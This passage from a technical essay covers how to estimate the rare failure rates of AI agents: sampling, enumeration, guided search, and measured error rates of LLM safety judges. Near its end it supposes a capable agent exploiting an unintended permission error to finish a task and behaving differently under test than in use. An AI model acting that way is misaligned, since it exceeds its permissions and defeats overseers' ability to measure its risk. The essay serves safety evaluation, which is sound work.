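The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides behaviour. In 10,000 rollouts of the 20-step agent, about 5,200 trajectories appear only once, so Good–Turing correctly estimates that 52% of the probability belongs to unseen trajectories. But each of the 500 unusual actions appears about 20 times, so the chance that the next rollout contains a new action is practically zero. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh warn in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) that merging situations into broader groups can hide gaps. When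 they divided wearable-sensor data finely, by activity, orientation and intensity of movement, about 95% of the probability was in situations with fewer than five examples.

A single run can also contain many new behaviours, which makes the usual estimate far too high. Lee and Böhme give the example of a program whose 100th run enters a rarely visited branch with about 1,000 new pieces of code. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one behaviour seen in no other run, which gives 0.03. On eight real programs, this estimate's typical error was a fifth of the usual estimate's. Estimates from agent rollouts with hundreds of tool calls would benefit from the same correction.

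Both versions assume independent runs from a fixed distribution, so they don't apply to a search that learns as it goes. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for such searches. A tester who relied on them might stop the search orders of magnitude too early.

### Ten thousand trajectories of the 20-step agent

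The table compares four ways of examining about 10,000 trajectories of the 20-step agent, whose true μ is 0.0020. Keeping the number similar makes the difference between coverage and precision clearest. The figures for the sampling methods are what a typical test would show.

| Strategy | Unsafe runs seen | Covered mass | Share of μ found | What the tester learns about μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerate the 10,001 most probable trajectories | 20 | 74% | 38% | Between 0.00075 and 0.265, with certainty |
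| Direct sampling | about 20 | 48% | 12% | Estimate with a 22% error |
| Proposal with deletion at 0.05 at every step | about 6,400 | 41% | 38% | Estimate with a 1.3% error |
| Proposal with deletion at 0.5 at the first step only | about 5,000 | 42% | 8% | Estimate with a 31% error |

Enumeration gives the least precise answer even though it covers the most mass. It counts only the trajectories it has visited, so the 26% it leaves unexamined could be entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Direct sampling doesn't depend on coverage, so it can estimate μ fairly well even when the unsafe trajectories it has found account for only 12% of μ.

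Enumeration's limits are certain, though, and it needs only about half as many model calls as 10,000 rollouts.

The well-chosen proposal is about 17 times as precise as direct sampling, but to choose it, the tester had to know which action was dangerous and roughly how to spread that action over the steps. The proposal that concentrates on the first step is still less precise than direct sampling, but at this sample size it usually produces about nine of the later failures, so the tester can at least see its error.

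All four strategies find the agent's only failure mode, so a developer who just wants to know whether the agent can delete the database could use any of them.

### A failure that only a search would reach

The ranking changes for an agent with a single, very improbable unsafe trajectory. Suppose an agent makes three choices, each from 100 equally likely options, and fails only if it picks one particular option each time. The unsafe trajectory has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million.

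Direct sampling needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing this failure. A test with 10,000 runs would miss it 99% of the time, and the tester would then report with 95% confidence that μ is below 0.0003. This bound is correct but 300 times the real value. Enumeration doesn't help either, because all million trajectories are equally probable and nothing would lead the search to the unsafe one early.

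Suppose the tester can see when a choice brings the agent closer to failure, for example by giving it access to a new part of the system. A guided search can then save the agent's state after each dangerous choice and continue from there. It needs about 100 attempts at each of the three choices, or 300 in total. If the tester knows the probabilities of the choices, the search also proves that μ is at least one in a million.

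Like the staged methods, the search depends on a score that measures partial progress towards a failure, so it reveals little about failures the score doesn't measure. Ten thousand ordinary rollouts, by contrast, have a good chance of revealing any failure that occurs in more than about one in 3,000 rollouts.

### When the judge errs more often than the agent

The comparison so far has assumed a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly flags one safe trajectory in 1,000, as in the earlier example, a million runs of an agent that fails once in 100,000 produce about ten true failures and 1,000 false alarms. The estimate of μ is then about 0.001, which is 100 times too high.

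Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because reweighting leaves the judge's labels unchanged. More runs only bring the estimate closer to the probability that the judge flags a trajectory, which is still about 0.001.

False alarms can also distort a count of failure modes. If every false alarm has a different cause, each one looks like a failure mode that appeared once, which raises the Good–Turing estimate.

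A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If the judge catches a share s of unsafe trajectories and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then

μ = (share of trajectories flagged − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from medical testing. When failures are rare, it requires a very precise estimate of f. In the example, a 1% error in f, or 0.00001, is as large as μ. Measuring f that precisely would take about 10,000 false alarms, which means about ten million safe trajectories with reliable labels.

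Having people reread the 1,000 or so flagged trajectories is much easier. If the readers are accurate, this removes the false alarms, but it can't find the failures the judge missed, which are among a million unflagged runs.

### Measured errors on agent trajectories

Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, tested five judges on 5,219 agent trajectories from four public collections. JEV is a model that returns fixed-format decisions without explanations, and GLM-5.2 was the best of the four ordinary language models. These error rates come from the study's counts, excluding runs for which a judge gave no valid verdict:

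| Collection | JEV: safe runs flagged | JEV: unsafe runs missed | GLM-5.2: safe runs flagged | GLM-5.2: unsafe runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 7.5% | 15% | 0.8% | 12% |
| ATBench500 | 12% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| TraceSafe | 25% | 36% | 4.2% | 40% |
| MCPHunt | 17% | 31% | 2.1% | 69% |

Even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table is about eight times the one in 1,000 assumed above. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a lower rate, 0.3%, on MCPHunt, but it missed 89% of the unsafe runs it judged. False alarms may be less common in routine work, because these collections include many deliberately difficult cases, such as an agent that encounters an attack and resists it. But several of the collections have only about 250 safe runs each, too few to show that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 1%.

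Other studies compared judges with people and reported only how often the two agreed. In *SIRAJ* (2025), a language-model judge matched human labels on 94% of 100 trajectories. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) had two people label each of 160 trajectories, and they agreed on 128. The judge, GPT-5.4, gave the agreed label to 109 of the 128, or 85%.

People disagreed on a fifth of those trajectories, so part of the problem is how to define "unsafe". *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a collection in which the human verdict on about 10% of trajectories depends on whether the standard is strict or lenient. If a failure has a probability of one in 100,000, even a small share of borderline runs could outnumber the clear failures.

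A program that inspects the environment can avoid some of these errors. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) compared a language-model judge with fixed rules and found that disagreements were rare. In most of them, the judge had passed a run in which the rules detected real damage, such as a leaked document.

Judges can also miss more on longer runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes on the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% on the longest third, although length may not be the only cause. If safety judges have the same weakness, they will do worst on long tasks, where an agent has the most opportunities to fail.

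A correction measured on one agent can therefore be wrong for another. In the same analysis, correcting each agent's success rate with error rates from the other agents was off by up to 19 percentage points. Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of each agent's runs. In their simulations, checking 12% of runs kept the average error to about 2 percentage points. An error that size is acceptable for a success rate, but it is 2,000 times as large as a failure probability of one in 100,000. If a judge missed five failures in a million runs, people who checked 10,000 of those runs at random would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of them.

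### How a capable player finds what random tests miss

Even with a perfect judge, a test that finds no failures applies only to the distribution it sampled. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies this with games. A language model writes a program that simulates a game's rules, and a planner uses the program to choose its moves. Developers typically accept such a program if it matches the real game throughout a set of randomly played games.

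One of the games resembles chess on a small board, with an extra rule that if play reaches 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program that omits the rule has a 36% chance of passing a test of 40 random games. It was right about at least 98% of the positions its planner considered. Yet a planner without the rule scored only 40% against an opponent that had it, compared with 49.5% when both had it.

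Aguilar Martín expresses the danger as severity multiplied by the chance of a miss:

expected harm = (harm if the fault remains) × (1 − r)ᴺ,

where r is the chance that one random game reveals the fault and N is the number of games in the test. The formula assumes that the developer would fix any fault the test reveals. In the study, showing the language model examples of the missing rule did not reliably lead it to add the rule.

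The contrast is extreme in Beacon, an artificial game in which players must survive eight rounds to reach a final guess. Random players reach it in one game out of 65,536, while competent players always reach it. Aguilar Martín deliberately built a simulation that was wrong only about the final guess. It passed a check on 2,000 random games, with no mismatches in 8,156 comparisons, but using it to play then led to a loss in all 1,200 games.

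By the rule of three, the 2,000 clean games show that random play reaches the fault in less than about 0.15% of games. That limit doesn't apply to a player that reaches the fault every time. Replacing one of the random games with one from a competent player produced four mismatches, and the test rejected the simulation. A search that explored the deepest positions first also found the fault, after expanding only 17 positions.

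The study concerns faults in simulated games, and Beacon exists only to demonstrate the problem. But an agent pursuing a goal could find a weakness in its environment in a similar way. Suppose a company's systems contain a permission error that only an unusual sequence of commands can reach. Random commands would almost never reach it, and a weak agent might give up long before it did. A more capable agent could reach it regularly if exploiting the error were a quick way to finish the task.

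Direct sampling avoids this mismatch if testers run the same agent on the same kinds of tasks it will do in use. The mismatch returns if they rely on another agent's runs, or if the developer later trains the agent to pursue its goals more effectively. If an agent can behave differently under test, its test runs may not represent what it does in use, which weakens every claim based on samples.
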